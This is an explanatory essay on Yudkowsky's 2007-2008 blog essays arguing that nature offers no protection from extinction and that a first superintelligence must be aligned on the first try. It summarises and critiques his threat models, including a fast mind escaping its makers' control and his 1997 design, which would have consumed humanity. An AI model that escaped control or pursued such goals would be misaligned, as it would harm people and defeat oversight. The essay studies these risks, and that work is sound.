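# The no-safety-net stance in the 2007 and 2008 rationalist essays on superintelligence

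## Which essays took this stance, and what prompted them?

In 2007 and 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays for the group blog *Overcoming Bias* about what might happen if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves. He made three main claims: nothing in nature protects humanity from extinction; a mind much faster and sharper than a human one could escape its makers' control after seeing very little of their world; and somebody has to work out how to make such a mind safe, even though nobody can yet see how. Together these claims make up the no-safety-net stance, a label that is not Yudkowsky's but fits his view that nothing in nature guarantees humanity survival, a fair test or a second chance.

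Yudkowsky still warns of the same danger in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares. A reviewer for the New Statesman (2025) remarked on how dramatically he had changed his mind since he began writing in the early 2000s. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), one of the essays in which he explained the change to the blog's readers, Yudkowsky dates it to late 2002.

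### The vocabulary

A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work that people do. Yudkowsky expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, because an AGI that could improve its own design might improve very quickly, a process he and others call an intelligence explosion.

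Yudkowsky used *Friendly AI*, with a capital F, for a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for humanity. He had used the term since 2001, when he described the design of a benevolent machine mind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He revised the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where "Friendliness" means the objective the builders are trying to achieve. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he meant the word to describe a mind's terminal values, the things it wants for their own sake, and its final behaviour. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any rival could still be Friendly, so long as it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. The exchange is reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

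Some regular readers had missed the definition. Tim Tyler complained in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that the blog had hundreds of posts discussing Friendly AI, but none seemed to explain the term. Another commenter wanted a formal definition before taking any of it seriously.

*Alignment* is the current name for the problem of making an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers intend. It is somewhat broader than Friendly AI, since a machine can do what its makers intend without aiming for the good of all humanity. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

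The remaining claim, the *first-try claim*, is that the first superintelligence must be aligned when it starts to act, because a failure would leave nobody able to correct it. Most of the later argument depends on this claim. When a bridge falls, engineers can study the wreck and build a better one, but they couldn't learn from a misaligned superintelligence that had killed or overpowered them. Yudkowsky came close to this wording in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), where he described "a challenge where death is the price of a single failure".

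### The blog and its author

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006. Its first post seems to date from the 20th, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The blog's *About* page gives its theme as "how to move our beliefs closer to reality" despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and the like. A few dozen people wrote for it, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. It had ties to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a regular contributor.

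AI was a minor topic on *Overcoming Bias*. The blog's description of itself, preserved on the LessWrong Wiki's page about the blog, lists several kinds of psychology, microeconomics, statistics and decision theory before "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then".

Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007 until the spring of 2009, when he moved to a new sister site, Less Wrong, and took his old posts with him. In a housekeeping note, *Misc Meta* (2007), he counted 40,965 words of posts for November and wondered why he had been feeling tired. In *Whither OB?* (2008), he put the blog's traffic at over a quarter of a million page views a month. One reader replied that the blog was the "Robin and Eliezer show" with occasional guest hosts.

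Not all of those readers were convinced by Yudkowsky's ideas. The blogger nameandnature (2008) recommended the site on 19 October, eleven days after the last of the main essays, and thought he was worth reading even for people who found his ideas about superintelligence silly, though the blogger had not decided whether they were. In the same post, the blogger fairly warned that Yudkowsky was self-taught and needed his clever commenters to tell him when he was covering old ground or had missed the standard arguments against his position.

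Yudkowsky worked as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation founded in July 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cato Unbound's short biographical note, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists Friendly AI as his research subject there. He therefore had a professional stake in the problem he was urging his readers to take seriously, and he did not hide it. *Beyond the Reach of God* even suggests that less committed readers occasionally donate to an agency working on existential risk.

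*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, explains most of why Yudkowsky spent two years blogging about cognitive bias. In it, he observed that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, since even villains need a world to act in. If the world is destroyed, it will therefore probably be by mistake. On that view, systematic errors in human judgement are themselves a source of existential risk, so a blog about them is a sensible place to write about AI.

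### The essays in order

A series on natural selection laid the groundwork in November 2007. The archive for that month on GreaterWrong, a mirror of Less Wrong, lists *An Alien God* and *The Wonder of Evolution* (both 2 November), *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (3 November), *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (7 November) and *Evolving to Extinction* (16 November), among others. Their common theme is that evolution produces intricate designs without caring about anything. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* concerns biologists who, before 1966, expected predators to limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. *Evolving to Extinction* makes the harsher point that a gene can spread through a species while driving it extinct. Joe Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* returns to the group selectionists when tracing Yudkowsky's mistrust of nature. By autumn 2008, the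 essays had moved from criticizing a comforting belief about animals to criticizing the same kind of belief about the human future.

The six main essays all date from 2008:

- **22 May, *That Alien Message*.** A mind that thinks fast enough and reasons well enough could work out its makers' world, and get free of them, from a trickle of data.
- **30 September, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.** Good intentions, careful arguments and a lead over one's rivals do not stop a badly understood AI project from killing everyone.
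- **4 October, *Beyond the Reach of God*.** The universe runs on physical law alone, and no outcome is too terrible for physical law to allow.
- **6 October, *On Doing the Impossible*.** "Impossible" usually means only that the speaker can see no way to do the thing, and years of work can change that.
- **7 October, *Make an Extraordinary Effort*.** Trying very hard along familiar lines may not be enough, so one must also try what nobody taught one to do.
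- **8 October, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*.** Building a Friendly AI looks impossible, and the right response is to intend to succeed all the same, knowing that one may lose.

Yudkowsky wrote all of these, as well as the 2007 series, so "the rationalist view" of superintelligence in this period is mostly his.

### What set him writing

*That Alien Message* responds to a claim Yudkowsky often heard, that there is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can deduce about the outside world from a finite amount of data. He agreed that there is a limit, but argued that it lies far above anything human scientists have achieved. The essay belongs to a long series on physics and scientific method. It follows a post on how Einstein worked, and GreaterWrong's list for May 2008 places it four days after *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*.

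The autumn essays have a more personal origin. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He had worked out that about 150,000 people die every day (some 6,000 an hour), and he reckoned in *On Doing the Impossible* that bringing the intelligence explosion forward by an hour would have been a reasonable achievement for his career. In 1998 he wrote a long treatise on building a self-improving AI. Brian Atkins, an entrepreneur who had just sold his company, asked him whether a team of reasonable size could do it. Yudkowsky said no, because it would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years. A year or two later he thought a small organisation could at least make a start. That led to the institute, with Atkins as its founding funder.

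Yudkowsky at first left safety out of his plan because he thought it obviously impossible, and also useless, to deceive a superintelligence about the right course of action. By 2001 he had accepted that Friendly AI was a real problem, but he was still pressing ahead. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and concluded that they would have been lethal if anyone had carried them out. He had known in principle that this could happen, but he wrote six years later that he had lacked any gut sense that "Nature was allowed to kill me".

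Yudkowsky was also arguing against other people. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* opens with his attempts to argue with would-be builders of AGI. The reply that bothered him most was that a project that stops to work on safety will lose to one that doesn't. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* is partly an answer to AI researchers who told him Friendly AI was impossible and to others who offered him quick fixes. The October essays also follow on from one another. *Beyond the Reach of God* ends with the question of what a child must do to solve an adult problem, which he tries to answer in the three posts on effort and impossibility.

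### Lessons first, arguments second

Yudkowsky meant the posts as raw material for a book on rationality. In a 2008 progress note, *Penguicon & Blook*, he planned to finish the important rationality sequences first, then perhaps spend a month or two on transhumanist subjects, either on the institute's own blog or, if readers really wanted them there, on *Overcoming Bias*. The essays reflect that plan. The lesson of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is how a clever person fails to notice a fatal mistake, and he ends it by saying that this was when his training as a rationalist began. *Beyond the Reach of God* contains far more about dictators and cellular automata than about thinking computers.

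The essays are vivid but hard to assess. They contain thought experiments, memoir and exhortation, but no estimate of how likely a misaligned superintelligence is. When asked for the odds that humanity will survive, Yudkowsky replied in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that he did not know how to put a number on it. An exasperated commenter reasonably asked for "a quantitative anything".

Objections came mostly in the comment threads. *That Alien Message* has 176 comments, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* 130, *Beyond the Reach of God* 281 and *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* 166, though these totals include comments added years later. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disputed the strategy in the thread under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, disputed a smaller point there. Yudkowsky had written that the field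 had no concept of working out what one does not yet know before building anything, and Goertzel replied that this was theoretical AI research, which plenty of academics already did. Hanson made his case in his own posts, in a debate with Yudkowsky that began in November 2008. They debated a narrower question than the essays covered, which was whether an AI could improve itself so fast that one project would overtake the whole world.

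### How the three claims fit together

The claim that nature offers no protection applies to asteroids and plagues as well as machines. On its own, it doesn't show that any disaster is likely, only that we can't rule one out by assuming nature would prevent it.

The claim about fast minds adds the danger of a mind that can outwit everybody. Ordinary mistakes leave survivors who can do better next time, but a mistake in building such a mind might not. People could not correct it, and nothing else would step in to do it for them. The first-try claim follows partly from this, but it also needs the premise that a mind built without full understanding would probably have the wrong goals. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky refers to this as "the smallness of the target in the search space", meaning that very few of the possible designs would turn out well for people. He mentions it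 as something he had tried to explain to others, and does not argue for it there.

So far, this could as easily be a reason to leave superintelligence alone as to work on it. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky had ever reconsidered AI as the best route to a better future, and quoted a message he wrote in December 2002. Yudkowsky had said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that humanity was not attentive enough to support it, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He meant that computing power would keep getting cheaper, and sooner or later somebody would build an AGI whether or not it was safe. The duty to attempt the work rests on that forecast. It requires solving the safety problem, but it doesn't require switching anything on. Yudkowsky could therefore write on 30 September that he should not have proceeded until he knew the ground was safe, and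 on 8 October that one should take on the impossible.

One of the claims is about the universe, one is about minds and evidence, and one is about what people ought to do, so an objection can apply to one and not the others. Hanson, for example, noted that Douglas Engelbart's team, which invented the computer mouse and built tools specifically to help it build better tools, never came close to displacing anyone. He also noted that farming and industry gave front-runners much less advantage than earlier breakthroughs had, mainly because information leaked. If AI spreads in that way, the makers of a failed first system would have capable rivals close behind them, some perhaps with better-behaved machines, and a second try might be possible even though the universe would be just as indifferent.

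## What does it mean to say that nature has no safety net?

Saying that nature has no safety net means that the laws of nature apply even when the outcome would be terrible. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky argues for this by comparing two universes. In one, a benevolent God limits how bad things can get. In the other, which is a *neutral universe*, every event follows from earlier events by fixed rules, whether or not the outcome is good, fair or deserved. Few of his readers would have denied living in a neutral universe, but he thought many of them still reasoned as though something limited how bad things could get.

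### A God who forbids only the worst

Yudkowsky, who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, begins with what he believed as a small child. Nobody expected God to grant every request, such as fetching a lemonade from the refrigerator, and an unanswered prayer proved nothing, since good parents also refuse their children things. But there were some harms God would not allow, just as parents who want a self-reliant child still don't let a toddler get run over by a car. A child could argue about where God would draw the line, but took for granted that there was one.

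The belief would have no content without some line past which God would intervene. Yudkowsky regards the idea of a God who never intervenes, however bad things get, as an obvious attempt to protect the belief from evidence. His own example of something over the line is true death, the complete end of a mind. Several commenters objected that some schools of Buddhism accept true death. Their correction doesn't defeat the argument, which requires only that there be some line.

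This guarantee is much weaker than a belief that everything turns out well, so it is harder to notice and disprove. It allows for wars, plagues and private tragedies. It rules out only the very worst outcomes, and if one of those had already happened to humanity, there would be no historians to record it.

### A world made of rules

To picture a world with no such limit, Yudkowsky uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It has no players. It consists of an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. All the cells change together, step by step. The online mathematics magazine Plus gives the rules:

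- A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours dies.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A live cell with more than three live neighbours dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

Yudkowsky misstates the rules of Conway's Game of Life. He writes that cells with three live neighbours "stay alive", cells with two stay the same, and all others die, which leaves out the rule that a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive. Take three live cells in a row. Under Conway's rules, the two end cells have one live neighbour each and die, the middle cell has two and survives, and the dead cells directly above and below it have three each and come alive. The row becomes a column, then a row again, and keeps alternating. Under the rules as Yudkowsky gives them, the end cells die, then the middle cell dies, and the grid is empty after two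 steps. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, since the missing rule has nothing to do with fairness either.

Mathematicians have proved that Life, under Conway's real rules, is Turing-complete, which means that with the right starting pattern it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Yudkowsky infers that a large enough pattern could be a creature that thinks and feels. One commenter called this a leap, and another pointed out that it assumes human thought is a kind of computation, which many theists deny. A third commenter noted that if consciousness requires an immaterial soul, then nothing in the grid can suffer and God has no reason to step in. The thought experiment is therefore a poor argument against religion and works better as an illustration for people who already think that minds are made of matter.

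Suppose somebody programs a Life world in which innocent creatures suffer torture. A God who watches everywhere could intervene by altering the computer's transistors. Yudkowsky therefore asks what pattern follows from the given starting cells and rules. This is a mathematical question that has an answer whether or not anyone runs the program, and not even God could change the answer without making a contradiction true.

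The rules of Conway's Game of Life include no check for cruelty. Creatures in the grid may fall ill because viruses happened to evolve too, and the illness need not teach them anything. A Genghis Khan in this world may murder a million people and live more happily than most, and nothing will rescue his victims unless the pattern of cells happens to work out in their favour. Yudkowsky then asks whether this world sounds familiar. The physics of our own world is more complicated than Conway's four rules, but it makes no exception for innocent people either.

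One commenter accepted the conclusion but not this argument for it, because the lowest-level rules of a system that can compute anything reveal almost nothing about what happens at higher levels. The commenter quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had once hoped to learn something about computation by finding the smallest possible universal computer. He didn't, because simpler machines needed more elaborate encodings. Similarly, a creature with feelings in the Game of Life would need a vast starting pattern, which would contain most of the rules the creature lived by. It might be impossible to build a tyrant who felt no gloom about his crimes. The commenter thought this unlikely, but pointed out that the question can't be settled from Conway's rules alone.

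This is a good objection, and it narrows what the thought experiment proves. Gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, move reliably even though they aren't written into the rules of Life. Fire brigades likewise exist without being written into the laws of physics. Another commenter replied that any constraint of fairness would then be "a property of people and societies", not something built into the basic laws. A neutral universe can therefore contain protections, but only those that evolution, luck or people happen to have produced, and they can fail. Yudkowsky says much the same near the end of the essay, where he hopes that people might one day "build some guardrails and put down some padding" with the help of a superintelligence.

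A reader, Ian C., asked whether a universe of cause and effect was really the more dangerous one. He argued that a bored deity could abolish humanity in an instant, whereas Hitler had to build tanks first, which gave the Allies time to prepare. The need for long and visible preparation, which large effects often have, is a real protection. How much it helps depends on how fast the preparation goes and whether anybody is watching.

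### What unbelievers go on trusting

Yudkowsky complains that many atheists have stopped believing in God but still assume there is a limit to how bad things can get. They now trust something else to provide that limit, such as democracy, technology or "positive-sum games" (dealings from which everyone can gain). He calls these things sacred to the people who trust them, because those people think they cannot lead to anything really bad, or at least not without some compensation. Such people might believe that liberal democracies will never legalise torture, or that technology has done so much good that no single invention could outweigh it. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake himself, believing until 2002 that human extinction was not allowed.

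Some versions of these beliefs are respectable. Somebody might hold that democracies seldom torture their own citizens because courts, newspapers and elections deter it. That belief includes a mechanism, so one can ask when the mechanism would fail. The deterrents might be much weaker during a war, for example, or when the victims are foreigners. Yudkowsky objects to the version with no mechanism, which he exposes by asking, "Who prevents it from happening?"

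He also proposes a test: before arguing about the probability of a disaster, a person should be able to picture at least one universe, running on consistent laws, in which the disaster happens and there is nobody to appeal to. Someone who cannot picture this may have given the disaster a probability of zero without noticing. Bayesian updating changes the probabilities of hypotheses according to how well each predicted the evidence, but a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence.

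The builders of the first atomic bomb passed this test. Some of them worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could imagine a lawful universe in which the air burned, so they had to work out whether ours was one. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) still counts the explosion as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

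The test is easy to pass, however, because one can picture lawful universes in which almost anything happens. Passing it can also lead to the opposite mistake. Psychologists have found that adding vivid detail to a story can make it seem more probable, although each extra detail can only make it less probable. Yudkowsky warned about this in his chapter on biases and global risks.

Whether atheists really keep a secular version of God's limit is a question for psychology. The closest research is on what Melvin Lerner called belief in a just world, the belief that people generally get what they deserve. In *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"* (1966), Lerner and Carolyn Simmons had students watch what they believed was another student receiving painful electric shocks. Most observers who could stop her suffering chose to. Those who expected it to continue tended to think less of her,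 as though she must have deserved it.

That supports part of the diagnosis. People who would never claim that the world is fair may still adjust their judgements to keep it looking fair, even if they aren't religious. But the students in the experiment changed their opinion of one victim after the fact, whereas Yudkowsky claims that people underrate future catastrophes because such catastrophes would be too unfair or too senseless. People might underrate them for more ordinary reasons. Bostrom suggested that so few scholars worked on existential risk because the gravest risks came from technologies people had only begun to understand, and because the subject was speculative, crossed too many disciplines and was depressing.

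The best direct evidence for the diagnosis comes from two readers' comments. One had expected to learn nothing from the essay, but then realised that "deep down" the future had never seemed really at risk. Another often felt an impulse to disbelieve in existential risks and had to suppress it deliberately. So the habit exists, at least among readers of *Overcoming Bias*, but nobody in the thread could tell how common it is elsewhere.

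### Evolution has no plan for the species

Natural selection is the closest thing in nature to a designer. It made eyes, wings and the legs of rabbits, so if nature had any goodwill, we might expect to find it there. In *An Alien God* (November 2007), Yudkowsky argues that selection has none. It consists only of genes becoming more common when their effects lead to more copies of them, with no "Evolution Fairy" to decide what would be a good idea.

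One of Yudkowsky's examples is the ichneumon wasp, whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. This troubled Darwin. The wasp's sting paralyses the caterpillar, and numbing the pain as well would take the wasp hardly any extra effort. Another example is old elephants, which starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They have finished breeding by then, so a quick and painless death would not reduce the number of offspring they leave. But it would not increase that number either, so selection has no way to make a gene for painless death common. "There's no advocate for the elephants anywhere in the system", Yudkowsky writes. The elephants' suffering serves no purpose, though many people who accept that nature is harsh assume that the harshness is useful.

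Selection doesn't work for the good of the species either. In *Evolving to Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagines two groups of animals on opposite sides of a mountain. Each mother in the first group has two sons and two daughters, while each mother in the second has one son and three daughters. Since one male can father many young, the second group will have 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren, so its arrangement looks better for a species that needs to recover quickly from a disaster.

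A shortage of males doesn't last. Every child has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, each male has more children on average than each female does. A mother who bears only sons will then have more grandchildren than her neighbours, and genes for bearing sons will spread until the numbers are roughly equal again. (Strictly, parents' investment in each sex evens out, so if sons took fewer resources to raise, there would be more of them.) Boys and girls are born in nearly equal numbers, which suggests that in humans the advantage to the individual has far outweighed the advantage to the group.

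The same process can go beyond slowing a population's recovery and cause extinction. Some male mice carry a gene on the Y chromosome that makes them father only sons, all of whom inherit it. In each generation, the gene leaves twice as many copies as its rival, even as females become rarer. If it took over completely, the population would have no females left.

Yet the gene stays uncommon. Yudkowsky mentions a speculation that this is because mice breed in separate groups, and the groups in which the gene takes over die out, taking it with them. He suggests that if mice could fly and migrate, they would probably form one big breeding population and the gene would wipe them all out. If that is right, mice do have a safety net of a sort, but it needs many groups and protects mice in general by letting particular groups die out.

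A Less Wrong user called rwallace made a similar point about human societies in 2009. *Why safety is not safe* recalls that China's ocean-going ships were arguably better than anything Europe could build in the fifteenth century, but that the great fleets were gone by the sixteenth. Progress continued because Europe was still there. "The saving grace has always been the outside", rwallace wrote, and globalisation may soon leave no outside. He argued that people worry about violent deaths from new technology and fail to see that a civilisation can also stagnate, run out of chances and fade away, so humanity should get into space as fast as possible. Nature does not protect cautious civilisations any more than reckless ones. Commenters sensibly answered that it was an empirical question which danger to fear more.

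Yudkowsky establishes that no rule prevents natural selection from destroying a whole species, but he offers little evidence that it does. His example is an imaginary gene that copies DNA perfectly. It spreads because most mutations are harmful, then leaves its species unable to adapt when an ice age arrives. He thinks diseases have probably evolved themselves out of existence many times, but doesn't know whether anyone has observed this. Biologists still don't know how often selfish traits drive a species extinct, because factors such as kinship, the policing of cheats and diminishing returns from cheating can hold those traits back.

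People also differ from mice in that they can see a threat coming. *Evolving to Extinction* answers this with the bystander effect. In one experiment, a student appeared to be having an epileptic seizure. A lone bystander helped 85% of the time, while groups of five helped 31% of the time. Yudkowsky feared that everyone would leave humanity's survival to somebody else. That worry is reasonable, but people who fail to use their foresight still have a different problem from mice, which have none.

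### Did the Second World War depend on one conception?

Yudkowsky describes a subtler form of belief in a fair universe, the feeling that big effects must have big causes. If Hitler's parents had made love an hour earlier, a different sperm might have fertilised the egg. Many people feel that so many deaths could not have depended on something so small, and that someone else would have taken Hitler's place. Yudkowsky calls this unreasonable. He gathered from his reading that Hitler's personality drove most of the events, often against the advice of Hitler's generals. He had heard of no particular evidence to the contrary, and thought people doubted it mainly because they refused to accept that the universe could make so little sense.

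One commenter cited as evidence the economist John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles was preparing another war. Hitler was an obscure army informer at the time, and Keynes had presumably never heard of him. The commenter compared Europe to a dry forest that many matches could have set on fire. After 1945 the victors did roughly what Keynes had recommended, through the Marshall Plan, and no third great European war followed. Another commenter, kilobug, also pointed to the crash of 1929 and the spread of fascism well beyond Germany.

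Yudkowsky's reply was milder than his essay. He wrote that without Hitler the century "would have gone substantially differently" and the war might not have happened, but that he had not meant Germany would have been perfectly fine. His critic thought "inevitable" was always too strong a word and agreed that some individuals matter more than others. He suggested that without Napoleon, revolutionary France might never have fought twenty years of continuous war. No military strongman appeared when the restored monarchy fell in 1830.

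So they disagreed about how sensitive one outcome was to small causes. Another comment used the term "macroscopic determinism" for outcomes that are not sensitive to them. A hungry person offered a tasty hamburger will almost certainly take it, and a government that prints a lot more money will get more inflation, whatever the individual molecules are doing. History presumably contains both kinds of outcome. Some great European war may have been likely no matter who led Germany, but its date, victims and result depended heavily on the leader.

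The example therefore works against Yudkowsky in one respect. He attributed his opponents' view to wishful thinking, but they turned out to have reasons for it. Those reasons are still no comfort to anyone who trusts history to come right in the end, because the robust trend they described was towards war. A neutral universe can have trends that accidents don't easily disturb, but those trends need not be good. People who rely on progress need to explain what sustains it, just as Keynes's admirer explained what made the forest dry.

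### Why extinction allows no second try

Saying that nature has no safety net means that nothing matches the problems humanity faces to its abilities or guarantees it a second try. A school, by contrast, sets exams at about the level of its pupils and lets most of those who fail resit them. Yudkowsky observes that a twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to escape death, and that "it isn't any different for planets". If humanity meets a problem that is too hard for it and the penalty is extinction, it goes extinct.

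People can learn from a disaster only if somebody survives it. A neutral universe therefore allows no retries after extinction, because nobody is left to try again and there is no God who might restart the process.

Bostrom had made this point in 2002. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. For one person, a stolen car is an endurable risk and a fatal crash is a terminal one. The equivalents might be a recession and a genocide for a country, and something like a thinner ozone layer and an existential catastrophe for humanity. Bostrom argued that our habits of dealing with danger come from long trial and error with poisonous foods, earthquakes, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents such as Chernobyl, all of which left survivors. The usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time cannot work for an existential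 catastrophe, because humanity could not recover from it.

If trials are independent and each carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, the chance of surviving one trial is 90%, which may seem acceptable, but it falls to 59% over five trials, 35% over ten, and 12% over twenty.

Now suppose that the risk again starts at 10% per trial, but failures are painful but recoverable, and people learn enough from each one to halve the risk. The first mishap comes after ten trials on average. The risk is then 5%, so the second takes another twenty, and the third another forty. After about seventy trials, there have typically been three mishaps and the risk per trial is down to 1.25%. If failures were fatal, the risk would stay at 10%, and the chance of getting through seventy trials would be about 1 in 1,600.

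One commenter, Zubon, pushed this to its limit: if there is any chance of annihilation at all, then over infinite time it will happen. Others replied that this is true only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If it starts at 10% and halves at every trial, for instance, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81%. (One of them thought it sufficient for the risk at the *n*th trial to be below 1/*n*. That isn't quite enough, since a risk of 1/(2*n*) still brings certain ruin in the end. The risks at all the trials must add up to a finite total.)

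So even where failure is fatal, people can reduce the risk, but they can't do it by learning from fatal failures. They have to reduce it before one happens, through theory, caution, or tests too small to kill everybody.

It can be hard to tell which disasters are final. Commenters on *Why safety is not safe* argued about whether industrial civilisation could be rebuilt after a collapse. One said that the easily reached minerals were gone, so a second attempt might never get started. Another replied that the wreckage of the first civilisation "would make better ore than any natural stratum". A third objected that used metals end up scattered and worn, and take more energy to gather. They did not settle whether a global collapse would be a harsh lesson from which people could recover or a permanent loss, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if millions survived.

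### What near misses can teach

A serious objection to the no-retries point is that people can learn about extinction without dying out. They can study near misses, smaller disasters of the same kind, and the misfortunes of other species. For example, the impact linked to the end of the dinosaurs was enough to show that asteroids are dangerous. Bostrom reported in 2002 that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and that a rocket with a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting one if astronomers saw it in time.

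The standard reply is that survivors see a biased record. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out the reasoning with a toy model. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain kind of catastrophe strikes during some period, and let *Q* be the probability that there will still be observers afterwards if it does. Suppose that there are always observers if it doesn't. Then the proportion of observers who find the catastrophe in their past is

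*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth, this comes to one in eleven. The catastrophe had an even chance of happening, but it looks rather rare to the observers who are left. The ratio of the true risk to the apparent one, here 5.5, is called the "anthropic overconfidence parameter". As *Q* approaches zero, so does the apparent risk, however high the true risk is.

The same formula shows how much of the objection still holds. If a disaster could not have killed off the observers, then *Q* is one and there is no bias. Survivors therefore have an unbiased record of smaller disasters, but how much they can learn from it about large ones depends on how similar the two are. The bias is worst for events that came close to killing everyone. According to one speculative hypothesis, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago reduced the human population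 to around a thousand. If so, a slightly worse eruption would have left no one to know about it.

For natural risks, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids most of the problem by using only how long humanity has lasted, not a list of known dangers. If the extinction rate is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the paper concludes that the true risk is almost certainly lower, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Using the roughly two million years of the genus *Homo* instead, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

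They then tested these bounds for survivorship bias. Humans may have had to develop language or science before they could study their own past, and perhaps only lucky lineages got that far. In the simplest model, where this step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, even if the step normally takes billions of years. Our species was already old when its scientists began to study its past, which suggests that extinction does not usually come within a thousand years. If it did, the few lineages that produced scientists would have done so while they were still very young.

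The exception would be if science always took, say, 195,000 years to develop and could never come early. Any species with scientists would then be at least that old, and we could learn almost nothing from its age about the danger it had faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves chance. They seem to be right, and if so, the reply about biased records is much weaker for natural extinction than it first appears.

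So an unprotected universe need not be very dangerous. Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, the natural risk is about 0.7% per century, and at 1 in 870,000 it is about 0.01%. Humanity has so far survived asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards without any protection. But the calculation covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced. There is hardly any record, biased or otherwise, for newer ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that no similar guarantee exists for nuclear war, engineered diseases or man-made climate change, and the same must be true of any technology that does not exist yet.

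### Possible and likely

Yudkowsky's thought experiment cannot fill that gap, because it treats all possible disasters alike. A commenter showed this by applying the thought experiment to one of Yudkowsky's own recommendations. *Beyond the Reach of God* encourages readers to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of a dead person's body in the hope that future medicine will revive it. But in a universe where anything can happen, the commenter asked, what if the first people able to revive the frozen belong to a theocracy that tortures them for a thousand years? The reply was that this was of course possible, but "It's still a probability game." That reply is right, and it applies equally to every catastrophe in the essay.

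Hanson agreed that very bad things can happen for little reason, but added that "we still want positive arguments" before assigning large probabilities to the particular ones Yudkowsky wanted people to worry about. Yudkowsky conceded that this was fair enough, but said that no amount of argument would convince someone in the mode of *zettai daijobu da yo*, Japanese for roughly "it'll definitely be all right".

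They were both right, but the essay can only persuade readers not to put the chance of a catastrophe at zero just because it would be awful. It gives them no reason to choose 50% over one in a million. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from craters and telescope observations. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky needed an argument about how such a machine would behave and what its builders were likely to get wrong.

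## What follows for someone who plans to build a superintelligence?

Yudkowsky's main example of a builder's mistake was his own 1997 AI design. *My Naturalistic Awakening*, posted on 25 September 2008, describes how he came to see that the design was lethal. Five days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he explained what he thought this meant for anyone planning to build a superintelligence.

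### What the 1997 design would have done

In 2002 Yudkowsky was comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produced it. He was also trying to write a science-fiction story involving a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen without any thinking. If C had to happen, so did B, which led to C, and so did A, which led to B. Natural selection, human intelligence and the imaginary effect had little in common except the kind of result they produced. He called all three *optimization processes*, meaning that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

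Until then he had pictured an AI as a sort of person, who might reconsider a foolish goal or realise what its programmers had really wanted. He now pictured a mechanism with two main parts, a model that predicts the results of each action and a utility function that scores those results. The mechanism takes the actions whose predicted results score best. Nothing in it checks whether the scores make sense, and a different utility function would lead it to pursue very different results.

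When he looked at the 1997 design in this way, he thought a machine built to it would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. These tools help with almost any goal, but the design apparently gave the machine no further goal to use them for, so humanity would have died for no purpose.

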